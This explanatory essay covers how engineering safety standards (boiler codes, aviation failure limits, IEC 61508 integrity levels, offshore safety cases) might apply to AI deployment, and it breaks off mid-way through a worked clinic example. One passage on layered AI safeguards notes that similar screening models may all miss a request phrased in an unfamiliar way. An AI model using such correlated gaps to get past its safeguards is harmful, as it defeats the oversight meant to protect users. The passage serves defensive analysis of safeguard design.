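# Safety standards for deploying AI systems: what engineering offers and why they are hard to write

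## What a safety standard is and how other industries came to have them

A safety standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements or methods for keeping a product, a process or an organisation acceptably safe. Engineers follow these standards when they build boilers, lifts, medical devices, cars and nuclear reactors. Since the late 2010s, governments, companies and researchers have tried to write them for artificial intelligence (AI) too, especially for deployment, which means putting a system into use by the public, by customers or inside the company that built it. People who want AI standards disagree about what they should contain, and some critics doubt that anyone can write a useful one yet. Older industries had similar arguments, and most proposals for AI would reuse the committees, inspectors and legal devices that came out of those arguments.

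### Standards, laws, guidelines and certificates

*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) uses the US government's definition of a standard, which requires "common and repeated use" of rules for products and for the ways of making them. A specification that one customer writes for one order is therefore not a standard. Most standards come from standards bodies, which write them through committees of experts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone has published more than 24,000, many of which exist to make parts fit together and have no bearing on safety.

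A law binds everyone it covers because a legislature passed it. A standard is voluntary until a law, a contract or a court gives it legal force. A guideline is advice, usually worded too loosely for an outsider to determine that a firm has broken it. The distinction between guidelines and standards is not always clear, though. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure, and it became the basis for much wider standardisation.

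Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. It can include issuing a certificate, which is an assessor's statement that a particular product or organisation has met the standard. The maker or an outside party can do the checking, and American boilers involve both. Under the rules in the Wisconsin State Legislature's *PG-104 General*, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) must first authorise a maker to use its stamp. The maker then stamps the boiler and signs a report certifying that the work complies, and a qualified inspector countersigns the report.

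### Four kinds of requirement

A standard can contain four kinds of requirement. Pressure vessels, which are closed tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure, illustrate them well. A boiler is a pressure vessel that makes steam. Most of the examples here come from ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944), the part of the American boiler code for tanks with no fire under them.

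A design requirement fixes what the thing must be. The maker of a riveted tank must use steel plate of named grades for the parts that take the pressure, and may not use cast iron for the seat of a safety valve. Thickness is the classic case. In a thin cylindrical shell, the stress pulling the metal apart is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. Once a code fixes the highest permitted stress, the minimum thickness follows:

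t = PR / S

where t is the thickness, P the pressure, R the radius and S the permitted stress. Take a shell with a radius of 30 inches, a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch (psi) and steel allowed 10,000 psi of stress. Its walls must be at least 0.3 inches thick, before the maker adds extra metal for corrosion.

A performance requirement states what a product must do. For example, the safety valves on a tank must let out enough steam or air to keep the pressure from rising more than 10 per cent above the permitted maximum. If the tank is rated at 200 psi, the maker can fit one large valve or several small ones, as long as the pressure doesn't exceed 220 psi.

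Process requirements concern how people make and inspect the vessel. Under the ASME rules, small tanks can be exempt from full inspection, but the welders who make them must still demonstrate their skill to an authorised inspector. If a tank will be used in corrosive conditions and nobody has experience of how it will wear, the code recommends frequent inspections until engineers know the rate of corrosion. They then use that rate to decide how often to inspect the tank.

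A management-system requirement covers how a firm plans, documents, checks and corrects its work. ISO 9001, a widely used quality management standard, sets requirements of this kind. A boiler manufacturer can adopt it as readily as a software company can, and it doesn't specify how thick a boiler's steel must be.

The choice matters because each kind of standard has different weaknesses. An inspector with a gauge can check compliance with a design rule in minutes, but the rule may forbid a better design invented later. A performance rule still applies to new designs, but only works if there is a test that predicts behaviour in service. Process rules help when flaws are hard to detect in the finished product, as in a weld, but a careful process can still produce a bad design. Management systems suit almost any industry because they specify so little about the product.

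### How American boilers got their code

James Watt opposed high-pressure steam engines because he expected them to explode, but competitors built them soon after his patent ran out in 1800. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on software safety, told this history as a warning to her own field in a 1992 essay, which the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprinted. When boilers exploded, makers added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Engineers did not yet understand what happened inside a boiler. They had also designed for careful operators, but the operators had little training, and owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding the valve.

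The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Lawmakers first provided compensation for the families of passengers who died through neglect but set no criteria for inspection, and the explosions continued. Meanwhile, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years on experiments, with apparatus paid for by the federal government, and disproved several popular theories about why boilers burst. In 1852 Congress passed a stronger law for steamboats and created the first federal agency to regulate private enterprise. Leveson credits this law with correcting the problem on steamboats, but that seems too generous, because in 1865 three boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and more than 1,500 people died. It is still the worst maritime disaster in American history, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

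Factory boilers had no such law. There were 159 boiler explosions in 1880 alone and more than 2,000 over ASME's first decade. Owners were also raising the pressure, and a typical rating went from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890. Insurers acted before legislators did. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates the specifications of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company to 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them the next year.

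On 10 March 1905, an old backup boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and shot up through three floors and the roof, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A manager at the Hartford company saw no carelessness in how the boiler was handled and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover" (J. F. Ahern, *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel*, 2015). After a second shoe factory blew up at Lynn in 1906, the governor demanded action, and Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules. The board published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. The rules were short and, among other things, limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi.

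Ohio drafted its own law in 1911, and manufacturers could foresee having to meet a different standard in each state. One campaigner for uniform laws described a boiler that carried twenty-two stamps to cover all the states that had a standard. That year ASME's president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a common code, and ASME chose a former member of the Massachusetts board to chair the committee. Some makers objected to any limit on pressure, railway managers wanted different inspection rules, and a Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The first edition, which ran to 114 pages, is dated 1914 but came out in 1915. By ASME's count, forty-nine of the fifty states and every Canadian province have since written parts of the code into law.

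Britain had begun to enforce high standards for boilers in the late nineteenth century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice Britain's population, far too small a difference to explain 27 times as many deaths. Better steel and better science, as well as the rules, must have contributed to later improvements in safety. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes decades of largely empirical progress, in which designers and operators learned from accidents, and catastrophic explosions are now extremely rare.

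### What made the code possible

Boiler explosions were easy to notice because they happened at a known place and time, killed people at once and left no doubt about which boiler had exploded, even when investigators could not find the cause. Engineers could also measure factors in boiler failure, such as pressure and the thickness and strength of the steel, so a committee could write a limit and an inspector could check it with instruments that everyone trusted.

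The technology had also settled, at least compared with its early decades. High-pressure engines had been in use for over a century when the code appeared, and engineers had understood how boilers generate steam for perhaps half that time. The rules still had to change, and by 1943 ASME had revised its 1925 section on unfired vessels nine times, but each revision could build on the last.

Finally, people with money and authority at stake wanted the rules to work. An insurer pays when a boiler bursts, so it has reason to inspect. State inspectors formed a National Board in 1919 to enforce the code uniformly. By 1924 it had commissioned 338 inspectors, and 75 manufacturers had the right to register boilers with it. Manufacturers wanted one stamp in place of twenty-two. But their support was not enough without the law. Boilers had kept exploding even though the industry had had a voluntary specification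 since 1889, sixteen years before Brockton.

### How a committee reaches agreement

A consulting engineer chaired the first boiler code committee. The other members were an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer, two boiler manufacturers and a mechanical engineer. Nobody on the committee represented the people who worked next to the boilers. Modern standards bodies have formal safeguards, which O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung list as open participation, a balance among the parties and a right of appeal. However, employees of the industry concerned still fill many of the seats.

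The stages a draft goes through have changed less than the membership. In the 1940s ASME published proposed rules in its magazine and invited comment before adopting them. Anyone with a question about an existing rule had to put it in writing. A subcommittee studied the question and reported to the main committee, which acted on it in a meeting and by postal ballot. The society's council then approved the answer, and the magazine printed it.

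For the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the European Commission sends a formal request stating which legal requirements a standard should cover. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts the text with experts who join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings and can raise problems, but they do not draft. After publication, the Commission reviews the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

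Agreement here means consensus, which does not require unanimity. Cihon (2019) points out in *Standards for AI Governance* that committees often reach consensus by making small changes to the text, and that standards bodies generally expect objections to rest on technical reasoning. He adds that the process is still political, because several versions of a standard may be technically sound but favour different parties. After publication, ISO reopens its standards for comment every five years, and its member countries vote on the changes.

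### How a voluntary document gains force

Some standards need no enforcement. A phone is worth more if it can call other brands of phone, so manufacturers adopt a common protocol in their own interest. Cihon calls these network standards and contrasts them with enforced standards, such as limits on factory pollution, where compliance costs the firm money and the benefit goes to someone else. Each firm gains by breaking an enforced standard, whatever the others do, so the standard works only if some institution rewards compliance or punishes violations. Most safety standards are at least partly of this second kind.

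A standard gains force most directly when a legislature or agency cites it in its own rules, which makes the text binding without anyone rewriting it. A US federal transport regulation did this with ASME's rules for unfired vessels. This saves officials from inventing technical rules, but the standards body usually keeps the copyright, so a small firm may have to pay hundreds of dollars for a copy of a rule it must obey.

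European law encourages makers to follow standards without requiring it. European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a product that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities must treat the product as meeting the matching legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. A maker may still prove compliance another way, but then has to make the whole argument itself. The Commission has asked for standards for high-risk AI systems on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and the work has run late.

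Contracts can also make a standard binding without a regulator. The US Department of Defense cites software and systems standards in its requests for bids, writes them into the contract and then judges the supplier's work against them. Large companies do much the same with their own suppliers. Lawsuits and insurance give firms further reasons to follow a recognised standard, since doing so strengthens their defence in court and may lower their premiums. World Trade Organization rules also push governments towards international standards, although few disputes under those rules have succeeded.

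### The case for using this machinery on AI

Cihon made an early case for international AI standards in 2019. He argued that countries competing to attract AI companies might loosen their rules, and that addressing this might not require new institutions, because ISO and similar bodies already had ways to get their standards adopted around the world. Shared standards could also build trust between rival developers, since a laboratory that publicly commits to a known procedure shows others something about its practices without exposing its research. His best evidence was ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems. Certification could cost a site more than $100,000, yet organisations in 171 countries held over 360,000 certificates in 2017.

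That is good evidence that firms will pay for a voluntary certificate, but weaker evidence that the certificate achieves its purpose. Cihon concedes that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems. He also saw a gap in basic research, where AI safety might need standards most. Market pressure works on things that customers buy, and basic research is far from becoming a product, so he expected no enforced standard for safe research unless AI researchers deliberately created one. The leading AI laboratories that worried about safety risks were then largely absent from the standards committees.

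O’Keefe and colleagues make the argument with "transformative AI" in mind, meaning systems powerful enough to change society profoundly. Their claim is mostly about how American law gets made. Experts in an industry converge on good practices, private bodies turn some of these into standards, legislators who want to regulate use the existing standards, and international bodies then spread them. If nobody has written down good practice for advanced AI by the time legislators look for it, the law will leave it out. O’Keefe and colleagues do not present this as the best way to regulate, and they accept that it is slow and favours uniformity over experiment. They urge researchers to examine whether the existing standards bodies are adequate. If not, they want researchers to look into a dedicated body that could start or update a standard very quickly, publish it for free and state how much risk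 the standard removes.

A reply under their post, evidently from Cihon, raises what may be the hardest problem for this plan. Standards normally spread good practice from the leading firms to everyone else, and have much less influence on the leaders themselves. If the gravest dangers come from the most advanced systems, an AI standard would have to change what the leading firms do, which standards rarely achieve.

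The workshops behind *Repurposing the Wheel* looked for lessons for AI in five other fields: banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. The Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two American think tanks, ran the workshops in 2022. Some of the lessons are encouraging. Developers adopted LEED, a private standard for green buildings, though no law required it, partly because efficient buildings save money. An international body that fights money laundering lists countries with weak controls, and 72 of the 98 countries it had listed improved enough to be removed.

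Other industries also show how standards go wrong. When banking rules allowed a range of debt levels, banks typically chose the riskiest, so Narayanan and colleagues advise anyone who writes a range into a standard to expect firms to choose its profitable end. Workplace-safety standards in the United States took more than seven years on average to develop between 1981 and 2010. The closest warning for AI comes from medical devices. A maker can win quick approval by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Through "predicate creep", a long run of small changes, each harmless by itself, can produce a device quite unlike the one originally tested. AI developers modify their models constantly, and nobody can reliably predict from the size of a change how much a model's behaviour will shift.

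AI lacks several of the conditions that helped with boiler standards in 1914. Narayanan and colleagues say AI standards have been slow to appear because people do not agree on what AI is, which makes it hard to agree on measurements, and because the technology changes quickly and behaves differently from one use to the next. Some of the harm is also less visible, since bias or misinformation can spread without any single event for an inspector to investigate. I see the missing science more as a guide to which standards to distrust than as an argument against all of them.

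Leveson argued that prescribing one method in a software safety standard can be useless or even raise the risk if nobody has shown that the method works, and that manufacturers may feel no duty to do more than the standard requires. She preferred standards that state general criteria for an acceptable method and let competent engineers choose.

The boiler committee argued about how strict to be, but its members knew they were regulating pressure, metal, valves and workmanship. What an AI safety standard should specify is still an open question. It could set a numerical limit on risk, or require the developer to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe. It could govern how the company is run, tie safeguards to what a model can do, or set separate rules for each use. Some people think it is too early for any of these, or that standards are too weak for the job.

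## The view that a standard should set a numerical limit on risk

A standard could state how much risk is tolerable and require the maker to show that a product stays below that level. A public body would choose the figure, because choosing it means weighing people's safety against the product's benefits, and engineers have no special authority over that trade-off. Engineers would then work out whether a particular design stays below the limit. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, already divides the work this way. IEC (2022) defines tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society".

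A numerical limit on risk is a performance requirement, so it would still apply after a change from one kind of AI model to another. A number also lets people work out how many failures to expect at a given scale, which a word such as "rare" does not. A service that handles a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times a day even if it failed only once in a million uses.

Errors are also easier to catch in numerical estimates than in verbal ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of a forecast that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold. If the damage then stays flat, the forecasters have to review their model, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is compatible with almost any outcome.

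### One in a billion

Aviation has the best-known limit of this kind. On a large passenger aircraft, a system failure that would kill several people must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

The figure goes back to Concorde, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, so they wanted all system failures together to cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total was impractical.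 They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure was derived from a rough estimate (the tenth) and a number chosen for convenience (the hundred). The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed to meet it and the accompanying rules have had an acceptable safety record.

The limit is looser for less severe failures. It is about one per ten million hours for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and one per 100,000 hours for a failure that significantly reduces safety margins.

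The FAA does not rely on the numerical limit alone. With narrow exceptions, it does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure is rarer than one in a billion. It also rejects a calculation that meets the limit if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For evacuation equipment, the FAA could not define scenarios with calculable probabilities, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also thinks that nobody can yet quantify flight crew errors.

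### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electrical and computer-based safety systems, and engineers use it in chemical plants, railway signalling and machinery. It applies limits to safety functions, which are actions that prevent a specific accident. In one of the IEC's examples, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, or the vessel may rupture. Engineers analyse the hazards to determine what the function must do, and assess the risk to determine how reliably it must do it.

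The standard has four grades of reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, give these ranges, which apply to random hardware failures:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in constant use | Chance of failing when needed, for a function in occasional use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
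| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Critical railway signalling often has to meet SIL 4. The last line of protection on an oil well is typically SIL 3.

The SIL a safety function needs depends on the gap between the existing risk and the tolerable risk. Suppose a machine without protection would kill someone about once in 10 years. A safety function that fails one time in 80 when needed, which is within the SIL 1 range, would cut that to about once in 800 years. If society will tolerate only one death in 8,000 years, the function has to fail a tenth as often, or the machine needs a second form of protection.

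### Dividing a target among layers

Dangerous plants usually have several layers of protection, so engineers divide the target among them. Suppose a tank would rupture and kill someone once in 10 years if nothing protected it, and the regulator will tolerate this once in 100,000 years. Together, the layers must make the accident 10,000 times rarer. An alarm with an operator who responds correctly nine times out of ten makes it 10 times rarer. A relief valve that fails once in 100 times makes it another 100 times rarer. An automatic shutdown system must provide the remaining factor of 10.

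Multiplying in this way is only valid if the layers fail independently. Take three safeguards that each fail once in 100 times. If they are independent, all three fail together once in a million times:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of one safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three, such as a power cut. That cause alone makes them fail together once in 1,000 times:

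1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000

The system is a thousand times less safe than the first calculation suggested, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before. Adding a fourth safeguard on the same power supply would barely help.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. IEC (2010), a part of IEC 61508 that gives guidance on applying the rest, includes a method for estimating the effect of such failures when they are caused by hardware. The FAA is stricter. It treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent, and it does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Its examples of common causes include local fires, leaking fluids, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

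AI developers also rely on layers. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen requests with a second model and check answers with a third. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for this approach because no single technique is reliable enough, but also asks whether the techniques share ways of failing. If developers build the layers from similar models trained on similar data, a request phrased in a way that none of the models learned to recognise may get past every layer.

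Ordinary software gives reason to worry that independently built systems will fail together. Nancy Leveson and John Knight tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes repetitions of this work with AI-written code. In one of them, covering 224 problems and twelve models, a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independence would have given.

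However, the shared model may not be the main reason that layers fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that defences around one model tended to fail together, but 71 per cent of the association came from differences in how hard it was to draw each harmful behaviour out of the undefended model. Safeguards from different companies could therefore fail on the same harmful behaviours. An AI standard that divided a risk target among layers would need developers to measure how often the layers fail together, because assuming independence could make the total wrong by a factor of a thousand.

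### A permitted failure rate for AI

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose applying the aviation method to AI. They observe that the EU's AI Act and the main American guidelines require developers to manage risk but do not define an acceptable level. Under their scheme, a public authority would set the maximum permitted failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which that limit applies, ε. The developer would then test the system, which would pass only if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate did not exceed δ.

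The tester doesn't need to see inside the model. For an image classifier, the tester takes a picture that the model gets right, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores fit a bell curve, the tail of the curve gives the chance that an alteration will cause an error. The tester repeats this for many pictures and averages the results, with a margin for sampling error.

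Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They borrow the limit of one in a billion per hour from aviation and divide it among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise:

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ δ

Here P is the chance of failure in each condition and ω is how often the car meets that condition. If glare affects a tenth of driving and the authority allots half the total risk to glare, the system may fail up to five times per billion hours of glare. A condition the car rarely meets can have a looser limit.

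This is a thought experiment, as Levy and Perl did not certify a real braking system. Their example also compares the chance of error per altered picture with a limit per hour. The two can't be compared directly, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, and a single misread picture might not stop the car from braking.

Language models are harder still, because in the researchers' tests, which added random typing errors to text, the scores often did not fit a bell curve and the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates still came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, which were around 94 per cent. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the error is more than a million times larger than a rate of one in a billion. Demonstrating a rate that low by testing alone would also take an enormous number of tests. The method does not cover deliberate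 attacks, and Levy and Perl leave the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. The method looks most promising for narrow systems that work in conditions people can describe and measure.

### Estimating the risk from frontier models

The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, raise a different problem, because much of the harm people fear from them would pass through the decisions of a criminal or a terrorist. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, propose a way to estimate it. They pick a set of representative scenarios, such as a type of cyberattack on a type of target, and break each one down:

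annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of getting through each step. Suppose that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs its victim $1 million. The annual harm is $20 million. If a new AI model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the harm rises to $80 million. A test of the model's hacking skill might have predicted the higher success rate but not the extra attempts.

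Few of these quantities are on record, so experts estimate them, first for attackers without AI, as a baseline, and then for attackers whose AI model reaches a given score on a test. Each expert gives a best guess and a range. A computer then draws values from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The experts might, for example, be 90 per cent confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above a certain level. A regulator could compare that figure with a limit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports tentative results from nine risk models of this kind. Because human experts are scarce, the paper also reports a trial of language models as simulated experts.

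AI companies rarely set numerical limits on risk. Their safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that testing for abilities does not necessarily replace estimating risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a policy under which the company judges whether a severe harm is plausible without explicitly estimating its probability, and models risk only after deciding which dangers to track. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the established practice is for an organisation to decide what risk it will accept before it begins its analysis.

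Risk models have serious weaknesses, many of which Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Expert opinion may be biased, and their choice of scenarios favours kinds of attack that have happened before. Their method probably underestimates risk where a few rare disasters account for most of the harm. It also doesn't estimate total risk, because they covered fewer scenarios so that each could be detailed enough to estimate. A regulator that set a limit on total risk would therefore have no complete estimate to compare with the limit.

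Some of this may improve with practice, but *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that nobody can fully list the harmful events frontier AI might cause. The British regulators who set the aviation limit had an accident rate to start from and a rough idea of how many ways an aircraft could fail catastrophically, and neither exists for frontier AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, likewise concludes that methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries have limited use here, because those industries can specify and bound the ways their systems fail. It adds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, although experts do not agree on what that is.

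### Why engineers set no failure rate for software

The hardest objection to answer comes from the engineers whose numbers AI researchers admire. Hardware fails partly at random, as parts corrode and burn out, and engineers can predict the rate by counting these failures across many identical parts. Software does not wear out, but a program with a mistake in it fails whenever circumstances trigger the mistake. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and faulty specifications and hardware designs cause such failures too. The IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, 44 per cent of which had their primary cause in the specification.

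IEC 61508 sets no numerical failure rate for software. According to an IEC explanation reproduced in Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, engineers can generally demonstrate the numerical targets only for random hardware failures and have to judge precautions against software errors qualitatively. Ladkin (2020) confirms in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the omission is deliberate. The standard instead recommends techniques for specifying, writing and testing software, with more rigorous techniques at higher safety integrity levels (SILs).

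Aviation takes a similar approach through DO-178C, its standard for airborne software. Complex systems have too many possible states to test them all, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process as evidence, and expects more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. Levy and Perl treat aviation as proof that engineers can verify a numerical limit for a highly complex system. But the one-in-a-billion calculation covers failures that engineers can treat statistically, and an AI model is closer to the software that they handle through DO-178C.

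Following the recommended techniques does not guarantee a low failure rate either. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, found no technical basis for linking the techniques in IEC 61508 to the rates that the levels imply. He used a formula for the worst failure rate to expect after testing:

λ ≤ N / (eT)

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures per hour, N the number of dangerous faults left in the program, T the hours of testing and e about 2.718. It assumes that engineers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure and that the pattern of use stays the same. Bishop applied it to a program of 200,000 lines, developed with SIL 1 methods and tested for 1,060 hours, in which one or two dangerous faults probably remained. The formula gave 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The equipment went on to run for 3,000 hours without a dangerous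 failure, so the formula was cautious, but that record was still far too short to support a claim of SIL 1.

Bishop still suggested a numerical limit, but on the dangerous faults left in a program, and developers would have to support it with evidence. That would be difficult for an AI model, because its errors are not in particular lines of code that someone could find and count. Process rules are hard to apply for a similar reason. As Levy and Perl point out, the usual methods of certifying software, such as reviewing the source code, depend on inspectors understanding what they inspect, and a neural network's behaviour is spread across its learned weights. Engineers who reject a failure rate for AI therefore can't simply use the rules they apply to ordinary code.

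A failure rate for software is most meaningful when the inputs follow a stable pattern. The camera in a car's automatic braking system is exposed to roughly the same mix of weather and traffic from year to year. But a chatbot's users keep finding new things to ask, and attackers search for whatever makes it fail, so a rate measured last month may be of little use today.

### Making the value judgement visible

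Levy and Perl reply that someone always decides how much risk to accept, however poor the measurements are. When a government sets a speed limit, it accepts the deaths that will still occur at that speed in return for faster travel. A developer that releases an AI system without a stated limit has also accepted some rate of failure, but people outside the company can't see what it is or object to it. If the limit is published, they can argue that it is too high, and a regulator can revise it.

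The aviation limit shows how useful this can be. Its assumptions are crude, but anyone can find and change them. If a modern airliner had 1,000 possible catastrophic failures instead of 100, the same overall target would limit each to a probability of one in ten billion per flight hour.

A precise figure could make weak evidence look more reliable than it is, and a company could advertise a certificate based on guesses. Levy and Perl also recognise that some uses of AI, such as emergency medical triage, have no agreed failure rate and no accident record to derive one from. They say that no major jurisdiction has yet begun setting such limits.

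A government could publish a limit before anyone knows how to prove that a system meets it. The FAA already requires more cautious assumptions when a manufacturer cannot validate the data behind a critical calculation. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer with poor evidence would need a wider margin of safety and would have to explain why it was wide enough.

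## The view that developers should have to argue that a system is safe

A limit on risk sets how safe a system must be, but does not specify how to show that the system meets it. Many safety engineers think a standard should concentrate on how developers show that a system is safe. It would require the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer would have to state exactly what it claims about the system's safety and present the argument and evidence to a critical reader.

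This approach suits technologies for which nobody can write a complete checklist. The boiler committee knew most of the ways a boiler could fail, so a maker who followed its rules had dealt with most of the danger. Any list for a newer technology will leave out hazards, and Leveson warned that a firm may feel no duty to go beyond the list. A firm that has to write a safety case becomes responsible for finding the hazards, including those that no rule mentions, and it knows its own product better than a committee does. A written argument also lets critics challenge what the company assumed and what it concluded from its tests, which a table of results doesn't show.

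### Piper Alpha

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It introduced them for its offshore oil industry after an explosion and fire on 6 July 1988 destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, and killed 167 people.

Until then, Britain had applied the same rigid rules to every installation and enforced them by inspection, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes. The energy department oversaw both safety and oil production, which some saw as a conflict of interest. Lord Cullen led a two-year public inquiry and made 106 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

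Under the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, the operator of each installation had to send the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) a safety case showing that it managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk from major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". In British safety law, this means that an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. After 30 November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation unless the HSE had accepted its safety case. The HSE could therefore keep a platform from operating because its safety case was poorly argued, even if nothing on board broke a specific rule.

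The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported a substantial reduction in risk, but the evidence came from calculations in a limited number of the operators' own safety cases, and other changes were under way at the same time. Nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. The evaluation estimated the industry's costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion, near the bottom of the forecast range. Managers generally supported the idea of safety cases but complained about the paperwork, and one objected to writing separate cases for installations of identical design.

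### The parts of a safety case

The top claim is that a particular system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Developers break this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as test results or maintenance records. The argument also depends on assumptions, for example that trained staff will operate the system. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail.

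Engineers often draw all this as a chart. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the main claim is a goal at the top of the chart, with smaller goals below it and references to the evidence at the bottom. Another common notation, called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, has similar parts with different names.

Robin Bloomfield, who was among the first to propose structured safety cases, and the computer scientist John Rushby have developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that the smaller claims in a safety case should together guarantee the larger claim they support. If they don't, whoever writes the case has to add the missing claim and support that too. Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what someone measured from what the developer wants to conclude. For example, a tester may find that a chatbot refused 990 of 1,000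 dangerous requests. To claim that it will refuse nearly all the dangerous requests that real users send, the developer needs a good reason to think that the test requests resemble the real ones.

A finished safety case should help people judge how safe the system is and how confident they can be in that assessment. The top claim can include a numerical limit, so a regulator could set the permitted failure rate and require developers to show in the safety case that the system meets it.

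### A worked example

Suppose a clinic wants an AI model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. Nurses answer the urgent ones first, and one nurse skims the routine ones for mistakes every hour. The clinic receives about 1,000 urgent and 50,000 routine messages a year. Its top claim is that sorting errors will leave no more than one urgent message a year, on average, waiting over an hour.

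The argument has two steps. The model mislabels at most 1 in 100 urgent messages, and the nurse misses at most 1 in 10 of those:

1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1

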